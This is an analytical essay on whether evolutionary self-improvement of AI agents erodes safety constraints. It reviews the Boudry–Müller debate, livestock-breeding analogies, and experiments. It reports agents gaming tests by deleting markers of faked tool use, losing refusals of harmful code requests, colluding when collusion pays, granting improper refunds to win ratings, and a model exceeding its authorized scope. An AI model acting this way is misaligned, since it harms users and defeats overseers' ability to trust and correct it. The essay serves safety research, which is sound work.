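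A weighted score also lets ability make up for a missing constraint. Variant 5 never asks, yet it remains the second most likely parent. A safety gate avoids this by excluding every variant that fails a test, whatever its task score. If the gate let through only variants 0 and 2, all parents would ask. The search would have to build mostly on variant 2, which solves 40% of the tasks, and give up the improvements that raised variant 5's score to 55%. With either method, the laboratory has to think of the constraint in advance and be able to test for it.

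### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose April 2026 paper distinguished breeder from ecosystem scenarios, called the domestication argument falsely reassuring. Boudry replied in an essay, a version of which Quillette published in May, and then in a letter to *PNAS*. The journal published the three authors' answer in July.

Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people set both of its benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that success on them largely determines which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues did not contest this in their published reply. But people also designed the test that one variant beat by deleting the markers used to detect faked tool use. People who set a benchmark control what it rewards, but they may find out only afterwards which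 behaviour they have rewarded.

The three authors also worry that selecting AI for cognitive capacity, unlike breeding animals for fur or milk, will erode control. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about agents. A chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can do damage through its command line even if it has no wish to dominate.

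They next objected that control over AI is decentralized, which they think makes its development look more like ecology than husbandry. When developers publish model weights and agent templates, anyone can copy and modify them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs with no central program, often without much thought, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. If anything, Boudry argues, varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on the same selfish type.

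The three authors had anticipated part of this answer, writing that even if a company selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm, but blames the people who do the selecting, as one would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

Boudry seems right that this selection isn't blind, but that doesn't help the laboratory much. Suppose a company publishes a scaffold that asks for approval before it deletes files, and users prefer copies in which somebody has removed that step. Those users are choosing deliberately, as breeders do, but the approval step still disappears from most copies in use. The laboratory can select for its values in its own archive, but not in copies it has given away. Meta has published the *Hyperagents* code, for example, so other people can run the same search with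 their own benchmark.

Deception raises a different problem, because a breeder can't select against what an animal hides. The three authors wrote that AI systems can already deceive people competently and keep hidden triggers through ordinary safety training. Boudry and Friederich had considered this objection. They said an AI that understood the selection criteria might hide its selfishness, but it would have to be selfish already, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Selection could build up selfishness gradually only if developers failed to respond over many generations.

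Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, a response to the July reply. Some moths have wing patterns that deceive predators because moths with such patterns leave more offspring. A language model gains nothing comparable from misleading a user, since its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. Boudry therefore thinks models only appear to deceive, and that they pick up this appearance from human writing.

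This reasoning fits a chatbot better than a variant in an archive, because the variant's chance of having descendants depends on its score. A variant that gets a misleadingly high score can gain descendants as a result, even if it has no selfish motive and doesn't understand the selection criteria. An archive therefore supplies the feedback that Boudry finds missing elsewhere, although in a short run that feedback has only a few generations to take effect.

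In their published reply, Müller and colleagues return to the worry that people who judge AI systems only by outward behavior may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that this approach carries some risk, but answers that breeders have always relied on outward behavior. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes or embryos.

Both claims can be true, and the disagreement is about how bad a missed failure could be. If a variant does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it passes 1,000 tests without failing. Missing a failure that rare could do more harm for a developer, who may have installed the same variant on a million computers, than for a dog breeder, who would have one dangerous dog.

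Developers have one advantage over dog breeders, because an archive records every edit as text they can read. Only the model inside the agent remains opaque. But reading thousands of edits takes a lot of work, and an edit can weaken a constraint even if its text never refers to that constraint.

Near the end of the exchange, Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle and called for regulation before the risks become obvious. Boudry objected that the principle ignores the benefits people give up, and cited opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. Unlike the other three, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good.

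### What happened to cows and hens

Farm animals are a better test of the analogy than dogs, because breeders have selected them on measured output and kept records of the side effects. Breeding for milk or eggs damaged other important traits, even if it left people in control of the animals. In two well-known cases, breeders later repaired at least part of the damage.

The average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk in 1950 and about 8,250 in 2000. Better feed and management explain some of the rise, and breeding for yield explains much of the rest. Over roughly the same period, cows became harder to get pregnant. The animal scientist W. R. Butler reported that in New York herds, the share of first inseminations that led to a pregnancy fell from about 65% in 1951 to about 40% in 1996. Larger herds and the strain of producing so much milk contributed, but genes that raise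 yield also tend to lower fertility. Breeders had not selected against fertility, but they had left it out of the score they used to choose animals.

In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture added a measure of fertility to its main breeding index, the weighted score many farmers use to choose bulls. Fertility stopped declining at around that time and has since partly recovered. Genetic testing and better timing of inseminations also helped, so the improvement wasn't due to the index alone.

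A simple calculation shows why the repair didn't have to cost much milk. Suppose breeders know each animal's genetic merit for yield and for fertility exactly, and the two have a correlation $r$ of −0.3. Each trait is in units of its own standard deviation. If yield has a weight of 1 in the index and fertility a weight of $b$, selection changes them in proportion to

$$\text{yield: } \frac{1+rb}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2rb}}, \qquad \text{fertility: } \frac{r+b}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2rb}}$$

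| Weight on fertility ($b$) | Gain in yield | Change in fertility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | +0.59 |

Breeders can hold fertility steady and keep 95% of the gain in yield. The share they keep is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two traits, so at a correlation of −0.8 they would keep only 60%. Müller and colleagues say in their reply that useful AI systems tend to be harder to control, which would make $r$ negative for usefulness and controllability. Whether a laboratory can preserve a constraint and still keep most of the gain in usefulness depends on how negative $r$ is, and for most constraints nobody has measured it.

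Measurement is the harder part even with cows. Only about 4% of the variation in pregnancy rates among American dairy cows is genetic, compared with about 30% for milk yield. Breeders judge a bull by its daughters. The reliability of their estimate (the squared correlation between estimated and true merit) is $n/(n+k)$, where $n$ is the number of daughters, $k = (4-h^2)/h^2$, and $h^2$ is the genetic share of the variation. With 100 daughters, reliability is 89% for milk yield but only 50% for fertility. Breeders could therefore select much more accurately for yield than for fertility, which higher yields were damaging.

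The problem with hens was that breeders compared individual birds rather than whole cages. A hen in a shared cage can lay more eggs by pushing others away from the food, or by pecking them until they stop competing. Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 20 extra eggs a year, and each of her eight cage-mates lays 5 fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens will prefer her, but comparing whole cages would show that she reduces her cage's output by 20 eggs a year.

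The geneticist William Muir tried the second approach on a line of White Leghorn chickens at Purdue University and reported the results in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The hens had their full beaks, which egg farmers often trim to limit injuries. Between the second and third generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237.

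A change this large in one generation is surprising, and some of it may have come from conditions that differed between years. Muir kept the unselected hens in single cages, so we can't use them to check this. In a separate comparison in twelve-hen cages, James Craig and Muir found that about nine in ten hens from a commercial strain died, compared with about half of the unselected line and two in ten of the group-selected line. Breeders had selected the commercial strain on the output of individual hens, but it also had a different ancestry, so that method may not explain all of its aggression.

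Muir could select against aggression without measuring it, because the egg count for a whole cage reflected the harm that each hen did to the others. Something similar might work for agents. A variant that a benchmark tests alone on a disposable machine loses no points for deleting other people's files. If several agents shared a machine and were scored on the number of tasks they completed together, a careless deletion would lower the score. This would protect only constraints whose violation hurts the other agents' work, so a variant that leaked a user's password would not be penalized.

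Breeders noticed both problems because they cost farmers money, but dairy fertility still fell for about half a century, or roughly ten generations of cattle. An archive could go through ten generations in a few days. The harm from a lost constraint may also fall on people other than the developer, which would give the developer less reason to look for it.

### What *Hyperagents* lets the agents change

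All of this assumes that people still control how the agents are bred. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determined what each parent should improve. *Hyperagents*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues that first appeared in March 2026, made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

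Agents can therefore change their prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and how they make future changes. They can't change the underlying model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they can't change how the system picks parents either. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable.

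In Boudry and Friederich's terms, the laboratory has let the meta agent direct variation but still chooses which variants survive, and they consider that choice more important. Handing over variation still matters for constraints, because the meta agent can read every earlier variant and its results and copy a good idea from another branch of the archive. A branch that has lost a constraint could regain it this way, if the meta agent had a reason to look for it.

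The habits of a meta agent can also outlast the run that produced them. Zhang and colleagues evolved hyperagents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading mathematics. Transferring only the meta agent gave a median improvement of 0.62 after 50 iterations, on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as transferring the whole program, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.10. If a meta agent had learned to shorten prompts by cutting warnings, that habit would presumably transfer too.

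Hyperagents also built tools to check their own work. One agent that judged research papers had come to accept 99% of them, so it was right only 49% of the time. The meta agent had added code that flags such lopsided results, and after a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. Developers would want this kind of self-monitoring for safety, but this fault showed up in the score. The meta agent would have had no such signal if a task agent had stopped asking for permission.

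*Hyperagents* makes a smaller change to how parents are picked, which strengthens selection late in a run. The original formula gives a variant that scores 90% almost the same odds of becoming a parent as one that scores 80%. *Hyperagents* centers the formula's curve on the average of the three best scores so far. If those are all about 90%, the 90% variant is 1.86 times as likely to be picked as the 80% one, other things being equal. This would strengthen selection for a safety term in the score, but also for any shortcut that raises the score.

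In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for picking parents. The rule began as a random draw, and at each step the newest agent in the archive applied its own version. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced it with a rule that added a bonus for variants with few children. Later versions also favored recent or unusual variants, and some increased exploration when progress stalled.

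| How the system picked parents | Median test score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.428 |
| By a rule the agents could edit | 0.491 |
| By the researchers' own rule | 0.532 |

The starting agent scored 0.030. With five runs per method, the differences in the table are not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that the agents chose any better or worse than the researchers.

People still set the evaluation in this experiment, but the agents decided how much it counted. Nothing suggests that they favored their own relatives or avoided cautious variants, but they could have, so a developer who wanted to protect a constraint in such a system would have to be careful about where to put it. The agents could delete a safety term from the rule for picking parents. If the term were in the evaluation, they couldn't change the result, but their rule could give it little weight. A safety requirement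 for admission to the archive is harder to get around, because the rule can only pick parents that are in the archive.

Zhang and colleagues see the fixed parts of the system partly as a limitation. They would like later versions to modify the search, the evaluation, the computing environment and eventually even the hardware. Each of these changes would take away some of the laboratory's control. Zhang and colleagues also warn that self-modifying systems may evolve faster than people can audit them. Rana and Singh, who want measurable thresholds, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine a model and the whole system around it. It could sensibly check who can edit the rule for picking parents.

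### What developers have a reason to select

Even a laboratory with complete control will select for safety only as long as it wants to, including when safety requires sacrifices. Boudry is fairly optimistic that laboratories will keep wanting to. He argues that companies, regulators and customers all press for obedient, helpful AI systems, and that when a model misbehaves, developers retrain it and select against the behavior in later releases.

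Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorized. OpenAI held back a new product, at least for a time, because the model failed to meet the kind of constraint that task benchmarks tend to leave out.

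However, OpenAI did so at the point of release. That protects users, but if OpenAI developed its next model from GPT-6.1 Astra, the new model could inherit the same fault unless further training removed it. The equivalent in an archive would be to test the variant that people deploy without changing any variant's odds of becoming a parent.

Competition can also change a developer's rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But how strictly the company selects for safety now depends partly on what its rivals do.

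A developer under pressure could reverse the direction of selection without removing safety from the score. In the earlier example, where asking lowers an agent's benchmark result by 10 points, selection favors asking when it makes up 20% of the score. If the developer cut that share to 5% to speed up the search, agents that never ask would have the advantage.

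## What experiments show about constraints that are not selected for

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, whose edits were mostly aimed at improving coding. They monitored the agents' performance and code changes but don't report measuring how often each variant refused harmful requests.

Without a test like that, the finding is weak evidence that constraints survived. The benchmark contains no requests for malware, and other constraints come up only occasionally. Suppose ten tasks in a run give a variant the chance to delete a file it should keep. If it does so 26% of the time, it still has a 5% chance of deleting none in that run. Reviewing the code would probably reveal a deleted instruction, but not every weakened refusal.

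### Losses that a coding benchmark can't reveal

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a large loss of this kind in SE-Agent, which had improved itself on SWE-bench, the benchmark from the main Darwin Gödel Machine run. SE-Agent used a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. It summarized strategies from its past attempts and read those summaries in later tasks. Shao and colleagues tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code, before and after three rounds of this process. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the evolved agent neither refused nor did what was asked, so the attack success rate alone understates how far the constraint weakened.

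Part of the loss was easy to reverse. When Shao and colleagues told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. The model still had its trained tendency to refuse, but the notes had partly overridden it.

Similar losses appear with other models. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested agents built on seven frozen models. The agents stored short lessons from harmless web and household tasks, and in later tasks they read the three most relevant lessons before acting. On three sets of harmful tasks, the attack success rate was higher with the lessons than without them in all 21 comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

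Longer prompts can make models less careful, so the researchers also tried replacing the lessons with extra description of the same length. These are the attack success rates for a web-browsing agent that kept adding lessons as it worked:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Extra text of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
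| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase. The lessons described how to complete tasks and contained almost nothing about when to decline one, which seems to have made the agents more willing to act. Agents that read more lessons at a time did worse. When agents also encountered harmful tasks and stored their refusals, safety declined less, but they started to refuse harmless requests too.

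Some of the increase in unsafe responses came from agents becoming more capable. The researchers read cases in which an agent's response had changed from safe to unsafe. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these changes, depending on the model, happened because a lesson fixed the format of the agent's output. This let the agent finish harmful tasks that formatting errors had previously blocked. In the web tests, the share was between 0% and 17%.

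Both experiments followed one agent as it changed, without selection among variants. The closest equivalent in an archive is an edit that adds advice to the prompt and weakens refusals as a side effect. That is transmission loss, which belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

### Gradual and sudden decline

In the household tests, attack success rose sharply at first and then leveled off, although safety kept declining in separate runs of more than 800 steps. An agent that reads only three lessons at a time probably shows most of their effect as soon as it has a few relevant ones. This early rise and plateau differs from the steady 1% loss per generation that Lin and colleagues use as an illustration.

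One run by Shao and colleagues had the opposite result. A customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B with a memory of past conversations, went through 100 simulated rounds, answering ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

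This is a single run with ten queries per test, so it isn't clear how common such collapses are. But the mechanism is plausible, and a developer who had extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would have missed the collapse. In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none of the seven models tested followed it without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the test doesn't measure how often agents would collect such experiences on their own.

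Changing the weights produced a more gradual decline in safety. Shao and colleagues had two small models train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems the models wrote, and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted downward throughout. In a related model, additional safety training afterwards raised that share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. These results would matter for archives only if the search also retrained the model.

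Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write tools and reuse them later. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of 25 cases, for example by unpacking an archive file without checking where its contents would go. This is a reason to inspect the tools that a search produces, but it isn't evidence of drift, because nobody measured how safely the same agents handled these tasks without reusing a tool.

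### Agents that update themselves and copies that don't

*SEABench*, a set of tests from September 2026, directly compares agents that update themselves with an unchanged agent. It simulates a personal assistant with access to one fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent does five tasks during which it may update either its instructions, its memory or its tools. It then takes five safety tests with updating switched off. The agent learns whether it completed the earlier tasks but never sees a safety score, so safety is an unmeasured constraint. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

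In the final tests, the agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that had not. The updated agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests. The copies failed none, but that zero comes from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tests that the copy passed, then revised the wording up to five times to find a version that an updated agent failed while its copy stayed safe.

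A fairer comparison includes every version they tried along the way:

| | Updated agent safe | Updated agent fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy safe | 2,088 | 514 |
| Copy fails | 242 | 591 |

The updated agents failed 32% of these tests and the copies failed 24%. The updated agents failed 20% of the tests that the copies passed, and passed 29% of the tests that the copies failed. Some of these differences are noise, because an agent can behave differently when it attempts the same task twice. But noise alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so updating seems to have removed constraints more often than it restored them. The search for failures exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount.

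If each further round of updating had the same two effects, the failure rate would level off at about 40%, though I wouldn't rely much on that number.

Agents that could change their tools failed 56% of the final tests, compared with 39% for those that could change their instructions and 37% for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, though it should have removed them by default. This is a concern for archives like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because many of that system's most useful edits were to tools.

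### When breaking a rule pays

In most of these experiments, agents were not directly rewarded for dropping a constraint. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a case in which they were. Their agents solved mathematics problems with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 units from their reward, or by unaided reasoning, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on hard problems, or about 42 on easy ones.

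Each agent did a series of easy problems, with a record of its earlier choices and rewards in its prompt, and then faced hard ones. Han and colleagues had trained two versions of one model to use the tool, by the standard methods DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) and GRPO (which trains on rewards). These are the results on hard problems:

| Model | Tool use at start | After five rounds | Accuracy at start | After five rounds |
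| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |

The agents learned something sensible about easy problems, then applied it to hard ones, where it led them to answer some incorrectly. The extra training didn't preserve the habit. After five rounds, both versions with the extra training were slightly less accurate than the version without it.

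Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a sudden collapse at a threshold, but the tool-use figures don't appear to show one. In the version trained with GRPO, tool use fell by 16 percentage points in the first round and by roughly 5 to 9 in each later round.

A second experiment fits the idea of a threshold better. Eight agents built on Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude in each of three rounds. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%; otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Those who stayed out kept what they had. Everyone then saw what the others had done. When collusion needed four agents, the collusion rate started at 77% among untrained agents and at 36% among agents that Han and colleagues had trained with GRPO to avoid colluding.

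Whether collusion then rose or fell depended on how many agents had to collude for it to succeed. When two or four were enough, collusion rose from round to round, even among the trained agents. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to nearly zero. So the same kind of agent lost the constraint when breaking it benefited the agent, and kept it or became stricter when breaking it left the agent worse off.

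This resembles selection in that successful behavior becomes more common, but no agent reproduced or disappeared. Each agent changed its behavior after reading the shared history. In an archive, the same outcome would require variants that break the rule to score higher and leave more descendants.

### A search over workflows

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues used a setup much closer to an archive. AFlow is a program that searches for better workflows, the sequences of steps in which an agent calls its model. It keeps a tree of earlier workflows, has a model rewrite one of them, scores the result and uses the scores to guide its search. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that does the tasks is frozen and the score doesn't measure safety.

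The search began with a one-step workflow in which the model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote an answer. It ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Shao and colleagues then gave the harmful requests from RedCode-Gen to both the original workflow and the one that did best on HumanEval. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning workflow looked harmless. It asked the model for three separate solutions, then used another step to combine them into one answer. That step tended to favor the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous. In one case, it chose a program that really contacted a malware operator's server over one that only printed a message imitating contact.

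By the earlier arithmetic for repeated attempts, three independent attempts and a last step that avoids refusals whenever it can would give a refusal rate of $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$, close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because Shao and colleagues ran the model on a setting that makes repeated attempts similar. If the attempts were nearly identical, other parts of the new workflow must have caused some of the drop.

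The Darwin Gödel Machine's search made the same kind of edit, but nobody has reported how that edit affected refusals in this case. Claude probably refuses such requests more consistently than Qwen2.5-72B, which would make the loss smaller.

This is the clearest case so far of a search for better performance producing a less safe agent, but it is one search, tested only at its start and end. The percentages fit a test of 160 requests, with 58 refusals before and 9 after, so chance in the safety test can't explain the drop, though chance in the search might. Making several attempts usually helps with programming problems, so selection probably favored the new workflow for that reason, and the loss of refusals was a correlated response. But if models often propose such workflows anyway, a search that ignored the scores could also have ended up with one, and Shao and colleagues didn't run such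 a search for comparison.

### An archive with out-of-date scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who studied the agent that stored permission checks, tested an archive more directly. Their 48 runs combined an existing evolutionary search program with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for picking parents and updating the archive. The variants were small programs that check whether a user has permission for an action. At first, the variants had to pass a full set of safety tests. After eight iterations, the researchers introduced a way for permission to lapse that none of the earlier tests had covered.

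Programs scored before the change kept their old scores, so the new requirement was an unmeasured constraint for them. In 22 of the 48 runs, choosing by recorded score returned the same unsafe program up to iteration 100. Each of those 22 archives also contained a program that handled the new rule correctly.

An archive can therefore preserve a constraint without passing it on to the agent that people use. The result is limited, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in all 22 runs, and the problem did not occur in any run where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them. The rules had also changed, and the unsafe programs' old scores didn't reflect this. Those programs had not lost anything through selection during the later iterations.

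### Prompts under market selection

Of these studies, only the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues both selects among variants and has a control without selection. Agents inherited only their system prompts. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the payment rules or any feedback, so none of them could have planned the outcome.

An agent's success depended on its balance, which started at 1,000 units. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens could continue indefinitely. In the market that fined wrong answers, an agent earned 100 units for a correct answer and lost a net 400 for a wrong one, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The random control replaced two agents each round.

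| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round | New agents per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | about 48 |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | about 19 |
| Random control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 48 |

In a population of twenty, 48 new agents amount to less than two and a half generations. The other market replaced less than one full population on average, and accuracy still more than doubled. Selection can act quickly when a trait determines which agents survive and the rewritten prompts vary a lot.

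In the market that charged for tokens, the fall in accuracy was larger than chance can explain. Accuracy didn't rise in any of the ten runs, and it ended lower than in the control in about 96 of the 100 possible pairings of runs (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). Compared with the control, selection lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points. This is about twice the 27-point drop within the market, because rewriting alone seems to have raised accuracy. Token use was also clearly below the control. In the market with fines, accuracy ended clearly above the control, but the rise in token use could have been due to chance or rewriting.

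The control's one flaw is that it drew parents from the whole population, while the markets drew them from the five most profitable agents. Having fewer parents increases random drift, so the markets would have varied more from run to run even without selection on any trait. The extra drift can't explain why accuracy never rose in ten runs, but it would matter more for a weaker effect.

Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy and token use but didn't test any safety constraints. Some of the evolved prompts would probably affect whether an agent follows such constraints. An agent whose prompt contains "Do not write a single word" isn't likely to ask for permission before it deletes a file. They have published the evolved prompts, including those from the control, so somebody could give agents with these prompts a file to delete and count how many ask first.

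### How much of this is selection?

Most of this evidence comes from single agents that accumulate experience. It shows fairly convincingly that ordinary, harmless self-improvement can weaken constraints, sometimes within a few rounds and without any change to the model's weights. In an archive, this would appear as transmission loss. We can infer much less from this evidence about whether selection worsens or limits the loss.

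The size of the losses may not carry over either. An agent that learns from experience has its lessons in context whenever it receives a harmful request, whereas many edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine change how a tool works and may not affect refusals. Researchers also tend to choose settings in which they expect to find a problem, and *SEABench* explicitly searches for failures. The starting agents in several of these studies relied on the model's trained refusals, so those studies provide little evidence about what happens to a written rule or a check in the code.

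Of the two experiments that come closest to answering the question, only the workflow search measured a safety constraint, and only the market experiment had a control without selection.

### The missing experiment

The next step is to run the same archive twice, choosing parents by performance in one run and at random in the other, and to give every variant a safety test that doesn't affect whether it is chosen. Both runs would start from the same agent, use the same frozen model and discard any child that can no longer edit code. If constraints weakened equally in both runs, the edits would be the cause. If they weakened faster when parents were chosen by performance, that would mean selection was removing constraints, and if they weakened more slowly, that selection was protecting them.

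The starting agent would need constraints that later versions could lose. Researchers could put an instruction in its prompt to ask before deleting files, add a check on file paths to its tools, and rely on the model's training for refusals. They could also include a line that has no effect on behavior and measure how often edits remove it. That rate would show how easily text disappears when neither selection nor the editing model favors keeping it.

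Choosing parents at random would also change the shape of the family tree, which affects how far an accidental loss can spread. A better control would copy the tree from a performance run. If the 12th variant in that run descended from the 7th, the 12th variant in the control would descend from the control's 7th, regardless of scores. Lines of descent would then be equally long in both runs, and random losses would have the same chance to spread.

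The safety test should cover every variant, because an average can hide unsafe ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that losses of ability in self-evolving agents tend to concentrate in a few lines of development, so individual lines can get much worse while average performance improves. The test should also count attempts separately from successes. It should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a variant that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

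With results for every variant, researchers could calculate both terms of the Price equation for each constraint. They could also rescore the same variants under a different evaluation, as Gong and colleagues suggest. This would show, without another run, how a different benchmark would have changed the variants' odds of reproducing.

The main obstacle to comparing random choice with performance selection is cost. Suppose 20% of variants lack a constraint under random choice and 40% under performance selection, and that these shares vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With three runs of each kind, researchers would have about a 25% chance of detecting the difference. With ten of each, they would have about an 80% chance, but at the original $22,000 per run, the 20 runs would cost $440,000 before any safety tests. Using a cheaper model or a smaller benchmark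 would lower the cost.

Researchers could do part of this work without new runs by using the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to rebuild the roughly forty variants in the main archive and giving each one 160 harmful requests, for a total of about 6,400 trials. If the original model is no longer available, a newer one would be enough for a first look. Results from one archive can't distinguish the effects of selection from chance, but they would show whether refusals became less common from ancestors to descendants, and which edits came just before a drop.

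## Whether safety can be measured well enough to select for it

A laboratory that finds the agents in its archive refusing fewer harmful requests can test each new variant for safety and use the results to help decide which variants reproduce. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) similarly suggests adding safety evaluations to the benchmarks for an agent that repeatedly edits itself, and using them to check each version before it writes the next edit. This is easy to program, but it favors variants that score well on the test, and a variant can score well without being safe.

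### Three ways to use a safety score

Suppose a laboratory gives four variants a coding benchmark and a set of harmful requests:

| Variant | Tasks solved | Harmful requests refused | Average of the two | On the Pareto front | Passes a 95% gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 94% | 82% | Yes | No |
| B | 58% | 96% | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 45% | 97% | 71% | No | Yes |

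Variant A is very capable and slightly unsafe. A weighted sum of task and refusal scores ranks it first. It solves 20 percentage points more tasks than C and refuses 5 points fewer harmful requests, so C overtakes it only if refusals get more than 80% of the weight. A would probably have the most descendants, and they would inherit whatever in its scaffold causes it to fail to refuse harmful requests.

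Another method drops a variant only if some other variant does at least as well on both scores and better on one. The remaining variants form the Pareto front. C beats D on both scores, so the search drops D and keeps A, B and C. This method doesn't require deciding how many solved tasks a refusal is worth. It also keeps B, which no weighting of the two scores would rank first, because B is slightly behind even at the weighting where A and C tie. However, the most capable variant is always on the front, no matter how unsafe it is. A would stay there even if it refused only 10% of harmful requests.

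A safety gate at 95% excludes A, along with any useful tools it has invented, and lets in D, the weakest of the four. The result also depends on luck. If the test has 100 requests and A's true refusal rate is 94%, A has a 44% chance of refusing at least 95 and passing. If the search produced five near-copies of A and tested each one separately, at least one would pass about 19 times in 20.

### AgentBreeder

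*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used Pareto fronts to evolve multi-agent scaffolds, in which several copies of a model take different roles, such as debaters and a moderator. It began with seven hand-designed scaffolds built on GPT-4o mini. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds by changing one parent or combining two. The program that prompted Claude stayed the same, so the scaffolds did not edit themselves, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents.

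To pick parents, the search sorted the scaffolds into groups with similar code, found the Pareto front within each group and drew from those fronts. Grouping gives unusual designs a chance to become parents even if a more conventional one beats them. The capability score came from one of three benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science). For the safety score, the scaffolds answered harmful questions disguised with known tricks for getting past refusals. Another model judged whether each answer was safe, using yes-or-no questions based on the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude.

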